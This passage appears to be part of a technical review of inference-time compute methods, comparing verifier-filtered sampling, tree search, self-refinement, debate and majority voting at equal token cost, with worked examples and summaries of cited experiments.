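The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one response, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which does not depend on N. With p at 0.2, τ at 0.9 and f at 0.3, a/s caps the chance of selecting a correct response at 43%. With eight draws, that chance is already 42%, although at least one draw is correct 83% of the time. In a dataset built by rejection sampling with this verifier, 57% of responses would be wrong at any budget.

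Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used the short tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier, then checked the passing programs with the longer tests of HumanEval+. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Iyengar has since measured the share of wrong programs that pass the short tests. It rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, so a verifier's error rate measured on one generator does not carry over to another. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs to begin with.

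Retrying also becomes riskier with each rejected attempt. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, a developer has a 56% chance of accepting a correct program and an 11% chance of accepting a wrong one. If the tests reject that attempt, the problem is probably hard, and the chances become 26% and 19% on the second attempt, then 15% and 21% on the third if the second is also rejected. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if compute is free.

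The cap may not show up in small experiments. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times f, so a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong responses lowers it by at most eight percentage points at N = 8 but may be the main limit at N = 1,000. False rejections matter most at the smallest budgets. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, filtering a coding agent's single attempt through a verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other attempt to use when the verifier rejected a correct one.

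If the verifier gives graded scores and the developer always takes the highest-scoring response, the success rate instead approaches the share of responses at the very top of the scale that are correct. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that this share can reach 100% when the scorer's errors are normally distributed, but the failure rate then falls more slowly than any power law, at about the rate of exp(−√(2 ln N)/σ), where σ is the size of the errors relative to the gap between right and wrong responses.

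Running more checks helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this by comparing one call to a randomly chosen judging model with a majority vote over nine calls. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and the extra calls changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, with 64 candidates per question, the extra calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

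### A response in two steps

A small example shows when it is worthwhile to check partial responses, as tree search does. Suppose a response has two steps, each taking half the compute of a full response and each succeeding with probability 0.2. A bad first step ruins the response. The developer can recognise a correct finished response without using any compute, and continuing from a saved first step does not require processing it again.

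An independent response succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so plain sampling needs 25 response-lengths per success on average. With a free and perfect check after step one, the developer needs an average of five tries to get a good first step, then keeps it and needs an average of five more to get a good second step. Each try generates half a response, so the ten tries total 5 response-lengths.

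Most of that saving comes from keeping the good step. If the search instead starts again after every failed completion, its cost per success is

$$\frac{0.5 + c + 0.5\,s}{0.2\,a}$$

where c is the price of one check, and a and s have the same meaning as before but refer to first steps. Every try pays for a first step and a check, and pays for a second step only if the check accepts the first. A perfect check has a = s = 0.2, which gives 15 response-lengths. A check that accepts 90% of good first steps and 30% of bad ones has a = 0.18 and s = 0.42, which gives 19.7. If each check costs a quarter of a response, the total rises to 26.7, and plain sampling is cheaper.

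A search can also try several second steps before giving up on a first one. The last column gives the cost for the best number of tries in each case:

| Check after the first step | Price per check | Restart after each failure | Best number of tries at step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 19.9 (three tries) |
| Accepts 90% of good steps, 30% of bad | 0 | 19.7 | 11.6 (five tries) |
| Accepts 90% of good steps, 30% of bad | 0.25 | 26.7 | 13.6 (six tries) |
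| Perfect | 0 | 15 | 5 (no limit) |

Branching without a check saves almost as much as the flawed check does with restarts. An experiment that compares tree search with independent sampling changes both the check and the reuse of earlier steps, so a gain does not have to come from the check.

Reading half a response takes about as many FLOPs as writing it, so a check by a reward model as large as the generator uses about 0.5 of the compute needed to write a full response. With restarts, even a perfect check saves compute only if it uses less than 0.4, and the flawed check only if it uses less than 0.19, which would require a reward model less than two fifths of the generator's size. A check that used no compute could accept 77% of bad first steps and still save a little, provided that it accepted 90% of the good ones. In this example, a fairly poor check that uses little compute is therefore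 better than an accurate one that uses a reward model as large as the generator.

The predicted advantage of search over plain sampling is much larger for longer responses. With five steps, each succeeding with probability 0.2, plain sampling needs 5⁵ = 3,125 response-lengths on average, while search with a perfect check after every step needs only 5, assuming the check uses no compute. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*: a verifier that can tell whether a partial text still has a valid continuation can make an intractable generation problem tractable. They also found that letting the generator erase its last few tokens and try again helped in practice. However, determining whether a valid continuation exists is harder than judging whether a step looks good, and a trained process reward model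 only estimates the answer.

### Cheap scores and costly checks

A developer often has both an unreliable reward model that uses little compute and a reliable check that uses much more, such as running a full set of tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out how to divide a compute budget between them. Writing and scoring a response uses c_rew units of compute, and checking one uses c_ver. The developer can write another response or check any response already written, and stops when one passes. The aim is to minimize expected total compute.

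Suppose first that the developer knows how scores are distributed and how likely a response with score r is to pass, written h(r). The best policy is then to check a response if h(r) exceeds a threshold t and discard it otherwise, where t solves

$$c_{\text{ver}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R)-t,\,0)\big] = t\,c_{\text{rew}}$$

and R is the score of a random response. The expected cost is c_ver/t. For example, let a fifth of responses score high and pass 60% of the time, while the rest score low and pass 5% of the time. If a check costs ten times as much as a response, t is 0.4, so the developer checks only the high scorers and pays 25 response-costs per success. Checking everything would cost 69. If a check costs a tenth of a response instead, t falls to about 0.015 and checking everything is best.

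Nobody knows h or the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Dughmi and colleagues assume only that h never decreases as the score rises, so the scores can be badly calibrated as long as their order is informative. Their policy, ADAP, works in rounds with budgets that roughly double. In each round it generates new responses, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, ranks them all by score and checks the top few. Easy prompts finish in the first rounds and use little compute.

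ADAP's expected cost is provably at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. This bound is far too loose for planning a budget, but it is valuable because it holds for every pair of prices and every prompt that the generator can solve at all. No policy can have such a guarantee without some assumption about how scores relate to passing, because in the worst case any policy then costs at least c_ver/(4c_rew) times the optimum, or 25 times if a check costs as much as 100 responses.

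In the experiments, ADAP did much better than the bound. With each check counted as ten responses, it used 3.0 times as much compute on HMMT contest mathematics, and 4.2 times as much on LiveCodeBench programming problems, as a benchmark that chose its budgets with hindsight. The practical alternative is to generate a fixed number of responses to every prompt and check a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. With the same average compute as ADAP, the best such rule solved 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88% of the programming trials, while ADAP solved all of them.

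Those success rates cover only problems for which the generator had produced at least one correct response. In mathematics, that was 27 of 60 problems, with 512 responses to each. ADAP would run forever on a prompt that the generator cannot solve, so a developer making a dataset has to add a spending limit. The theory also assumes that the expensive check is always correct. If that check accepts wrong responses, the cap a/s applies to all the responses it accepts, whether or not they are correct.

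## Audits of refinement and self-chosen answers at equal token cost

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared six elaborate prompting methods with self-consistency, most of them under the limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question described earlier. They used five models, including GPT-4, and 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three benchmarks test mathematics, one tests everyday reasoning, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts. Self-consistency generally won on all of them except HotpotQA, where it did about as well as debate and Reflexion and lost to Plan and Solve. Plan and Solve tells the model to plan before answering, but the version tested also drew several samples and took a vote.

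In a debate among six copies of a model, the first six calls produce independent answers, so debate and self-consistency have the same accuracy up to that point. Each copy then reads the other answers before writing again, and after that accuracy rose more slowly than it did with further independent samples. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of the answers, which is high when answers differ and zero when they all agree, fell every round. A vote gains little from copies that already agree, and the later rounds use the most tokens because each copy has so much to read.

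One method, Tree of Thoughts, did beat self-consistency. It has a model propose several next steps, evaluate them itself and continue from the best, so it is a tree search without a trained verifier. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, the tree search won by a wide margin because self-consistency's accuracy levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, it fell well behind self-consistency. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 evaluated them, accuracy fell from GPT-4's 76% to 72%, and the cost of 100 puzzles fell from $159.87 to $33.53. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 evaluated them, accuracy fell to 38%. The puzzle suits tree search unusually well, since every step leaves fewer numbers to combine and dead ends are fairly easy to recognise.

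GPT-4 was poor at judging its own answers to ordinary questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it approved 99% of its correct answers but also 84% of its wrong ones. On MATH, the figures were 91% and 54%. By the formula a/s from the previous section, keeping only the approved answers would raise the share of correct ones from about 93% to 94% on GSM8K, and from about 55% to 67% on MATH.

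### Where the gains from self-correction came from

A refinement loop depends on the same judgement, because the model has to decide whether its draft needs changing. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models that made this decision without outside help. Some earlier papers had reported large gains from loops that stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

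Random guessing could have produced most of that gain. The questions have five options and the loop allowed two retries, so a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would have reached 87.9%. When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction and 41.8% after two. Accuracy fell much less on GSM8K, from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer on that benchmark, but when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

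Huang and colleagues also compared debate with self-consistency at equal numbers of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds wrote nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K. Self-consistency reached 88.2% with nine independent responses and 85.3% with six.

Huang and colleagues also ran a test closer to alignment data, in which the model writes text to a set of requirements. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised the score on this task from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Refining that response took seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1%. In this case the critique had corrected incomplete instructions, which a developer could have completed at the start with almost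 no extra tokens.

### Thirty-six comparisons at realised cost

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark and no confidence intervals, so they could not rule out chance as the cause of differences of several points. In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with proper error estimates, using three open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Mirzaei tested seven methods on each of the two smaller models and four on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons with self-consistency across the two benchmarks.

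The baseline needed only one pool of 16 independent solutions per question. Mirzaei repeatedly drew subsets of 1 to 16 solutions from the pool and took the most common answer in each. This gave an accuracy curve for the baseline, which was used to match each method at the number of output tokens it actually used.

All methods answered the same questions, so their results could be compared question by question. To calculate the confidence intervals, Mirzaei redrew the 150 questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time. The Holm correction then raised the standard of evidence for each comparison, since testing seven methods at once makes it likely that one looks unusual by luck.

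No method was reliably better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten were reliably worse after a correction for multiple comparisons applied separately to each combination of model and benchmark, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference. Only two remain reliably worse when the correction covers all 36 comparisons: best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500, 14.1 points below self-consistency, and a version of Reflexion with compulsory retries with the 7B model on MATH-500, 10.1 points below.

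Self-Refine, compulsory Reflexion and best-of-8, in which the model selects from its own answers, fell below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons, a more consistent pattern than the significance tests suggest. Mirzaei grouped these methods only after seeing the results, and comparisons that share questions are not independent, so the 18 results are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be.

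The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns use the same eight samples.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Self-consistency at Self-Refine's cost | Best-of-8, chosen by the model | Most common of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
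| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer. Its three rounds of critique and rewriting used about five to six times as many output tokens, and new mistakes offset any repairs. Using the same number of tokens for independent samples would have added 3.6 to 6.3 points in those rows.

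Truncation explains some of the deficit on MATH-500. Each call could write at most 1,024 tokens, so some solutions were cut off before they reached an answer. This hurts methods that return one answer more than voting, which can ignore unfinished samples. Mirzaei repeated the 7B comparison on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had finished. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant, while best-of-8 moved from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 above it, a significant difference. These were the easier questions, so neither comparison is clearly the right one. The GSM8K results don't have this truncation problem, and Self-Refine was still reliably worse there with the 3B and 7B models.

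### Choosing an answer or counting answers

The last two columns of the table are the cleanest test in the study because they use the same eight samples and differ only in whether the model picks the winner or a program counts the answers. Counting scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher with the two smaller models. With the 7B model, it scored 2.0 points higher on GSM8K and 1.3 higher on MATH-500, and neither difference was significant.

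The smallest model chose the first solution listed about three quarters of the time, which looks more like a preference for position than a judgement of quality. Larger models lost less, mainly because they departed from the majority less often. On MATH-500, the model's choice differed from the most common answer on 55 of 150 questions at 1.5B and on 24 at 7B. When the two differed and one was correct, the 7B model's choice was correct only a third of the time. It would have to be correct more than half the time to beat taking the most common answer. Mirzaei saw no clear trend toward that threshold, although the estimate is very rough with so few disagreements. A verifier trained specifically to judge solutions may succeed even though this prompt did not.

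Methods that reread their own text look best when only output tokens are counted. As in the 3B example given earlier, counting input tokens as well widened best-of-8's deficit at 1.5B, from 7.7 to 9.1 points on GSM8K and from 8.1 to 9.3 on MATH-500. At 7B, the differences remained too small to distinguish from zero. Mirzaei kept no record of the critiques and messages from Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, so could not do the same recount for them, but it would have made their results look worse too.

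Measuring actual token use also showed that Reflexion never retried with the 1.5B model. The method retries only if the model judges its own answer to be wrong, and the 1.5B model approved every answer on both benchmarks. Reflexion still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, slightly above the baseline at equal token use, because it used only 323 tokens per question, for a single answer and a short verdict. A paper that reported only accuracy and the permitted number of rounds would have wrongly credited the 1.5B model's results to reflection. When Mirzaei made retries compulsory, the method used 1,197 tokens per question and scored 71.3%, which was 5 points below the baseline, though the difference was not significant. The 3B model did retry, on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

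Mirzaei's own analysis at first contained a similar error. The program scored best-of-8 by the most common of its eight answers instead of the one the model chose, so the method appeared to do as well as the baseline. The error became apparent only because two figures that should have differed matched to the decimal place.

### Refining eight samples before the vote

Bilal and colleagues argue for combining refinement with voting. Their method refines each of eight solutions four times before voting. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. They tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was higher than with an ordinary vote over eight samples by 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 7.4 for Ministral-8B and 12.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

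The paper's FLOP formula, given earlier, covers every call and any reward model, but the baselines received less compute than refinement. The paper reports how many more FLOPs refinement used than a single answer and than the eight-sample vote. If eight samples use eight times the compute of one answer, those differences imply that refinement used about 6 times as much compute as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 21 times for Ministral-8B, 23 times for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With an equal budget, the vote could have used roughly 48 samples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 270 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

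Those extra votes might not have helped much. When Bilal and colleagues grouped similar solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average number of groups rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. Voting accuracy also levels off, as the previous section explained. But a larger vote can still add about as much as the average gain of 4 or 5 points, so that gain can't be credited to refinement until somebody runs the larger vote.

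The biggest gain is too large for that explanation. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with the ordinary vote to 58.0% with refinement. Little of this gain came from criticism, since the method still reached 55.6% without the critique step. The starting point also looks low. A single answer scored 26.2%, compared with 47.3% in Mirzaei's experiment, which used the instruction-tuned version of the model. Many first solutions may have been unfinished or in a format that the answer checker missed, in which case later passes would have fixed the presentation more than the reasoning. A better first prompt could have had much the same effect, as it did in the writing task that Huang and colleagues examined.

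Some of the other gains are small in absolute terms. The same model improved from 17.5% to 32.5% on a set of 40 competition problems, which is six more problems solved. Bilal and colleagues also report that, for some models and rounds, corrections to individual solutions did more harm than good. The final vote hid many of those mistakes, so a good part of the gain may come from the vote.

### Models that already check their own work

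Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and often check and revise their work as they go, so they might be better at using an extra round of reflection. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (December 2025), Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues tested ways of dividing a fixed number of chain-of-thought tokens, or thinking tokens. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives their results for a total of 24,000 thinking tokens, averaged over the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

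| Use of 24,000 thinking tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 63.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Three attempts and a vote | 61.7% | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| One attempt, feedback and a revision | 63.3% | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| Three attempts and a summary | 76.7% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Five attempts and a summary | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

In the summary methods, the model reads all its attempts and writes one final answer. Iacobacci and colleagues consider this the best approach overall, but the evidence is weak. With 60 problems, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, and the one outstanding result, 76.7% for Qwen3-8B, disappears when the number of attempts goes from three to five. Revision after feedback did no better on average than one long attempt.

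Iacobacci and colleagues set a minimum number of thinking tokens and added the word "Wait" when a model tried to stop early, but they set no maximum, so a method could use more than its nominal budget. They also counted only thinking tokens, which left out the tokens the summary methods read from all their earlier attempts. Voting may have scored lower than it should have, because the program that extracted each answer could miss one in an unusual format.

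In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) investigated why revision does worse than independent sampling. They had Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs write up to eight solutions per problem, either independently or one after another with earlier solutions in view. Independent solutions did better in both mathematics and programming. In mathematics, simply telling the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix its mistakes.

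This comparison holds the number of solutions equal, but not the number of tokens. The models used far fewer thinking tokens once they had an earlier solution to read. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its previous programs, its later attempts averaged fewer than 2,000. An equal token budget would therefore have allowed longer chains of revisions, but in that setting Gemini's accuracy stayed flat as the chain grew.

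Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. Independent samples benefit from a final vote or selection, so the researchers applied the same step to the revised solutions, which narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. To test whether longer inputs caused the gap, they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming question, and accuracy did not fall. They also compared variety and found that successive revisions resembled one another more than independent solutions did, and sometimes repeated the previous one word for word. In one example, Qwen3-14B used the same faulty argument in two consecutive solutions and answered 147 both times, when the correct answer was 735.

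The result changed when Gu and colleagues gave the models feedback from outside the model: error messages from a full set of tests, including tests that competitors would not see. With this feedback, revision matched independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two DeepSeek-R1-trained models, but not for the smaller one. The comparison was fair because both approaches used the full tests, revision for feedback and sampling for selecting a solution. A developer with good tests for a programming prompt can reasonably use them either way.

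### When reading takes room from reasoning

A model that reads drafts or messages also has less room to write if both have to fit within the same limit. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, work out what this means for debate. Suppose that each of n agents has a window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. The question takes q tokens, each message from another agent takes m, and fixed instructions take c. The room left for reasoning is

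$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

With a 2,000-token window, a 100-token question, 300-token messages, five agents and no fixed instructions, each debater has 700 tokens left, while an independent sample has 1,900. Self-refinement also loses m tokens to the previous draft, without the benefit of a vote.

Let p be the accuracy that one agent would reach with unlimited room, and φ(g) the fraction of p that it reaches with g tokens. At equal numbers of votes, debate can beat self-consistency only if reading the messages raises p by some amount Δ that satisfies

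$$\Delta\,\varphi(g) > p\,\big(\varphi(g_{\text{SC}}) - \varphi(g)\big)$$

where g_SC is the room that an independent sample has. If p is 0.8, and φ is 0.95 with 1,900 tokens and 0.85 with 700, the messages would have to raise the achievable accuracy from 80% to more than 89% just to make up for the lost room. When Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ directly, it was small and sometimes negative.

Debates with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks gave 980 combinations of window and group size. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of them. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. With a window of 1,200 tokens it led by 42 points, or by 13.7 excluding cases in which debaters had almost no room to reason. By 6,000 tokens the lead was below one point.

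Even when debate ties in a large context window, it uses more tokens, because debaters read each other's answers and then write again. The window limits only what each agent can handle at once, not the total number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also found that self-refinement gained little for the tokens it added.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general argument for using one agent when thinking tokens are equal. Agents write their messages M from a context C that a single agent could read directly, so the messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than the context does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)). This limit is sound, but it assumes a reader that uses its context perfectly, which real models do not. Independent samples contain no outside information either, and voting over them still helps. The lack of variety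 that Gu and colleagues measured better explains why sampling beats revision.

The strongest models in these audits are from the 2025 Gemini 2.5 family, and most of the others have fewer than 15 billion parameters. More capable models now exist and may judge their own work better. Mirzaei's test would be an easy way to find out, since it only requires checking which answer is correct when the model's choice and the majority answer differ.

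### Responses with no answer to count

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, where a program can check whether two responses agree. Most preference data has no such answers to compare. For example, two helpful replies to someone who has lost a job may share no sentence. No reply is the most common one, so majority voting can't be the baseline for such data.

The problem arises even in competitive programming, not only in open-ended conversation. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) points out that solutions there cannot be put to a vote by comparing their outputs alone. Its system instead has the model judge each program several times, and uses the verdicts to rank programs and guide revisions. When scores are tied, it ranks the program with fewer revisions higher, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program.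 Unlike the models in Mirzaei's experiments, this model had been trained in verification.

Mirzaei accepts that voting is an unusually strong alternative to refinement in mathematics. Where voting isn't possible, the alternative might be a sample picked at random, and self-criticism could well beat that. A critique can also find more to improve in an essay or a piece of advice, which can get better in many small ways, than in a calculation with one correct result. The test with human judges by Madaan and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this, although it allowed refinement more calls.

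For open-ended alignment data, the suitable baseline for refinement is best-of-N with a verifier that played no part in the refinement. In the worked example, refinement writes as many tokens as five or six independent drafts. A fair test would give both methods the same full instructions from the start, let the verifier choose the best of those drafts, and have people compare it with the refined response without knowing which is which. The verifier's compute would have to count towards the total for best-of-N. If the verifier is another language model, its bias towards certain positions or styles also affects the comparison, whereas a program that counts answers has no such bias.

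## Controlled tests of tree search and trained verifiers

Most of the models in those audits judged their own work without being trained to, whereas tree search usually relies on a separately trained verifier. The two-step example above suggests that an accurate check that uses little compute should save a lot of compute overall, while a flawed check as large as the generator should save none. Many experiments don't test this fairly because they count the generator's tokens but not the verifier's.

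### Difficult problems and small budgets

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, an influential early test, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH problems. They trained a process reward model on the results of rollouts instead of human labels. They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the language model solved them, and chose the best method for each group. To avoid inflating the result, they chose the methods on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

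The best method depended on problem difficulty. Revising a draft several times worked best on easy problems, while independent samples or tree search worked better on harder ones. On the hardest problems, extra compute of any kind helped very little. Choosing the method by difficulty let revision beat best-of-N while using a quarter of the compute. With the same approach, tree search nearly matched best-of-N using a quarter of the compute at some budgets, and the gains were clearest at small budgets.

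These savings don't count the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem. If a search matched best-of-64 with the compute of 16 responses, it would save 48 responses per problem, but the difficulty estimate used more than 40 times that many. Someone making training data would have little reason to search after drawing 2,048 samples, since these would already include correct solutions to almost every problem the model can solve at all. An estimate from a few samples might be good enough, but the experiment did not test one.

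*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared search with sampling on GSM8K and MATH-500, using models that included Llemma, a family trained for mathematics. MCTS did badly in these tests. It can generate dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods, many of them only to evaluate branches, and it often left solutions unfinished, so there were fewer answers to vote on.

Their alternative, REBASE, uses no rollouts. At each depth, a process reward model scores all the partial solutions, and the search divides a fixed number of continuations among them using a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares. If three partial solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and there are 16 continuations to divide, they get 7, 5 and 4. Beam search might drop the weakest one. REBASE keeps more variety, which is useful because the final answer comes from a vote weighted by reward scores.

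REBASE beat both sampling and MCTS in every setting that Wu and colleagues tried. With REBASE, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma was about as accurate as the 34-billion-parameter one while using half the FLOPs, and at every budget it beat the larger model when that model used ordinary majority voting. But the FLOP count depends only on the generator's size and the number of tokens it writes, so it omits the reward model, which scores every step in REBASE but only finished solutions in the sampling baseline. As in the worked example, this difference can double the total unless the reward model reuses its stored results, in which case it disappears.

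### How accurate the scores have to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, also from 2024, Chen, White and colleagues varied the verifier's accuracy by using the correct answers to build artificial verifiers with chosen error rates. They then compared tree search and iterative correction with plain reranking on database queries and mathematics problems. Both methods needed a verifier that was right at least 90% of the time to improve clearly on reranking, and language models acting as verifiers did not reach that level. Tree search also took at least ten times as long as reranking, so the accuracy needed at equal compute would probably be higher.

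Reward models, like the program tests discussed earlier, may be accurate for one generator and not for another. Snell and colleagues first trained their reward model on a public set of human step labels for GPT-4's solutions. It worked poorly on PaLM 2's solutions, and even best-of-N selected responses that the reward model overrated. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also notes that process reward models often score another generator's responses inaccurately, and recommends choosing a search method to suit the reward model. A developer who changes generators may therefore need new step labels or rollouts before searching again.

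### Ten, twenty and thirty thousand tokens

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, February 2026) is a good test of search under strict limits. Each method could use up to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. The researchers tested three open models on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems. GenPRM-7B, a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step, scored all the candidates, and every method returned its highest-scoring answer.

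They also introduced a form of MCTS that accounts for the remaining budget. The selection rule has the same two parts as the UCT formula above, but multiplies the bonus for little-explored branches by the fraction of the budget left. As tokens run out, it also favours deeper branches, which are closer to an answer, and becomes less likely to open new ones. Ordinary MCTS behaves the same way whether it has 30,000 tokens left or 300, so it may start branches that it can't finish.

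The table gives accuracy averaged over the three budgets, with three runs at each.

| Model and benchmark | Independent sampling | Ordinary MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
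| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Ordinary MCTS did worse than independent sampling in five of the six rows. The budget-guided version did better in all six, but only by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, or one to five problems. Its accuracy also depends on its settings. Miyamoto and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings once each on MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 tokens, and accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 70.9%. The worst combinations only equalled independent sampling.

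The other baselines were mostly weaker. Refinement scored about the same as a single answer on MATH-500, much as in the earlier audits. LiteSearch, a tree search that stops once it finds an answer with a high enough score, left part of its budget unused and was less accurate. Beam search did especially badly in a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, solving 32.8% of the MATH-500 problems with 10,000 tokens, compared with 63.2% for independent sampling. Even with 30,000 tokens, beam search solved fewer than 63.2%. It keeps a beam of five and generates ten continuations for each, so every level requires 50 new steps. If a step takes 50 tokens, 10,000 tokens are enough for only four levels.

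Most of GenPRM's scores were close to 0 or 1, so they helped identify clearly bad steps but were of little use for ranking the promising ones. This may be why the added complexity of ordinary MCTS brought no benefit.

Counting only the generator's output leaves out input tokens and all of GenPRM's computation, as Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge. If GenPRM's analysis of a step is as long as the step, including it doubles the number of tokens written. Independent sampling also has this uncounted computation here, because GenPRM scored its solutions step by step too. A majority vote would not have needed GenPRM, but the mathematics experiments did not include that baseline.

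Miyamoto and colleagues had no suitable reward model for a separate test on 120 university physics questions, so they scored each unfinished solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the correct answer. With these scores, ordinary MCTS beat independent sampling by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3-32B. The subject changed along with the scoring method, but the contrast with mathematics fits the idea that whether search works depends on the quality of partial scores.

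Those better scores relied on known correct answers and a lot of generated text that was not counted. In a solution of ten equal steps, evaluating the first step requires five completions of nine steps each, or 45 steps of text, but the token limit applied only to the step being evaluated. Using known answers is legitimate when making training data, but a fair comparison would have let independent sampling use as many extra tokens as the completions did.

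Miyamoto and colleagues also counted the finished solutions each method produced, which is closer to what a developer making data needs. With Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 tokens for each MATH-500 problem, independent sampling produced 1,528 finished solutions, 37% of them correct. Budget-guided MCTS produced 2,261, 77% of them correct. That is about three times as many correct solutions for the same number of output tokens.

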